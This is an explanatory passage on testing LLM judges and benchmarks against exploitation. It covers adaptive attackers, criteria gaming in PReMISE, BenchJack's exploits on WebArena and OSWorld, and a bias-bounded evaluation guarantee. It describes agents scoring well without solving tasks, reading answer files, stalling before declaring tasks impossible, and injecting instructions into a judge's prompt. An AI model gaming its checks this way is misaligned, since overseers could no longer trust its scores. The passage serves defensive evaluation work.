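The test result also applies only to attacks and essays like those in the test. A pupil who can submit repeatedly and see the marks has a much better chance of success. If each new attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%. A pupil who learns from each mark could do better.

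Li, Huang and colleagues observed this difference when they tested Jev, a decision model, as a filter for harmful requests. None of the eight ways they tried of forging its structured input got a blocked request through. An adaptive search, which revised its attacks based on the model's answers, succeeded on 5 of 50 requests.

### Testing with an attacker that adapts

An operator can use a language model as the adaptive attacker. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) give an attacking model the judge's criteria and have it write responses that should score highly but violate a criterion's purpose. Because the attacker may accidentally write a good answer, a second model, shown neither the attacker's strategy nor the score, checks whether each high-scoring response is an exploit. After the researchers rewrote the criteria to address the failures, the share of attempts that fooled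 the judge fell from 46.4% to 36.0%.

In a comparison of criteria from different sources, judges agreed with one another most closely under one set, but a different set was the hardest to exploit. Several judges can share the same weakness, so their agreement isn't evidence that they are hard to exploit.

BenchJack extends the search to the software around the judge. The system, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, directs a coding agent to audit benchmarks for other AI agents. The coding agent maps how a benchmark produces its scores, looks for flaws, then builds and runs an exploit. BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task.

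One of these benchmarks, WebArena, tests whether agents can complete 812 tasks on websites. For some tasks, it inserts the agent's final answer directly into a judge model's prompt, with nothing to mark where the answer begins or ends. An agent could therefore write instructions to the judge in its answer.

The audit doesn't show how often this would work. BenchJack's exploit mainly relied on a different flaw, which let the agent's browser open the files containing the correct answers. For tasks scored by a judge, a stand-in program answered in the judge's place, so no attack reached the real judge. Wang and colleagues rated most of the prompt-injection flaws they found as mild. The missing markers are still worth adding, but their absence from a template doesn't measure how vulnerable the judge is.

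For an operator, the most useful result is that blocking known exploits did not reliably prevent new ones. After a coding agent patched the benchmarks, the original exploits almost always failed. But when BenchJack audited the patched versions again, only four of the ten patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, an agent could originally pass some tasks by immediately declaring them impossible. The patch required other actions first, so in the new exploit the agent waited a few times and then declared the task impossible.

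Up to three rounds of patching and auditing removed all the exploits that BenchJack could find in WebArena and OSWorld, though a different auditor might find more. So after a repair, the school needs to give the attacker details of the repair and another chance to search, not just rerun the old attack.

Wang and colleagues also suggest a simple test in which an agent returns only empty answers. Any task that gives it points has a flaw. The school can do the same with a blank essay, which should never get a passing mark.

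### What bias-bounded evaluation guarantees

Tests can only find biases, whereas Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a mathematical limit on their effect. Their method changes one item in a batch at a time, for instance by reformatting it, and measures how much the scores change. The typical change is

Δ = √(E‖f(D) − f(D′)‖²)

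where D is the original batch, D′ is the batch after a random change, f gives the judge's scores and E is the average over such changes. The method then shrinks all scores towards a central value and adds random noise. For the adjusted scores M, it guarantees

P(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ

The probability that the scores change by more than a chosen tolerance τ is at most δ. On Arena-Hard-Auto, with τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the adjusted scores of four judges correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

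The guarantee requires τ to be larger than Δ√(2/δ), so with these settings Δ must be below about 0.035 points. If reformatting an essay typically changes its mark by 0.5 points, the school has to shrink all differences between marks to about 7% of their original size, and a gap of 4 points becomes 0.28. The theorem sets a maximum for the noise but no minimum, so the shrinking makes the guarantee possible.

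Shrinking reduces real differences in quality by the same proportion as the bias. If the school adjusts its pass mark in the same way, the same essays pass, apart from changes caused by the noise. The guarantee therefore limits how far scores can move, but not how many decisions a bias can reverse. It also doesn't ensure accuracy, since a judge that gives every essay a 4 would satisfy it.

The guarantee applies only to one fixed batch of texts and one way of generating changes. It covers an unknown bias only if that bias typically has no larger effect than the measured ones. It also assumes the operator knows the true value of Δ, but the method estimates Δ from a sample and may set it too low. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest using a larger sample or a safety margin.

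They contrast their method with *Trust or Escalate*, an earlier framework in which a judge with low confidence abstains or passes the case to a stronger model. That framework guarantees a minimum rate of agreement with people on the cases it decides, which is closer to what a school needs, but it requires human labels and works only for pairwise comparisons.

Neither the tolerance nor a small δ protects a school against a pupil who looks for the judge's weakest point. The probability in Feuer and colleagues' guarantee is an average over random changes, but this pupil chooses the change that raises the mark most.
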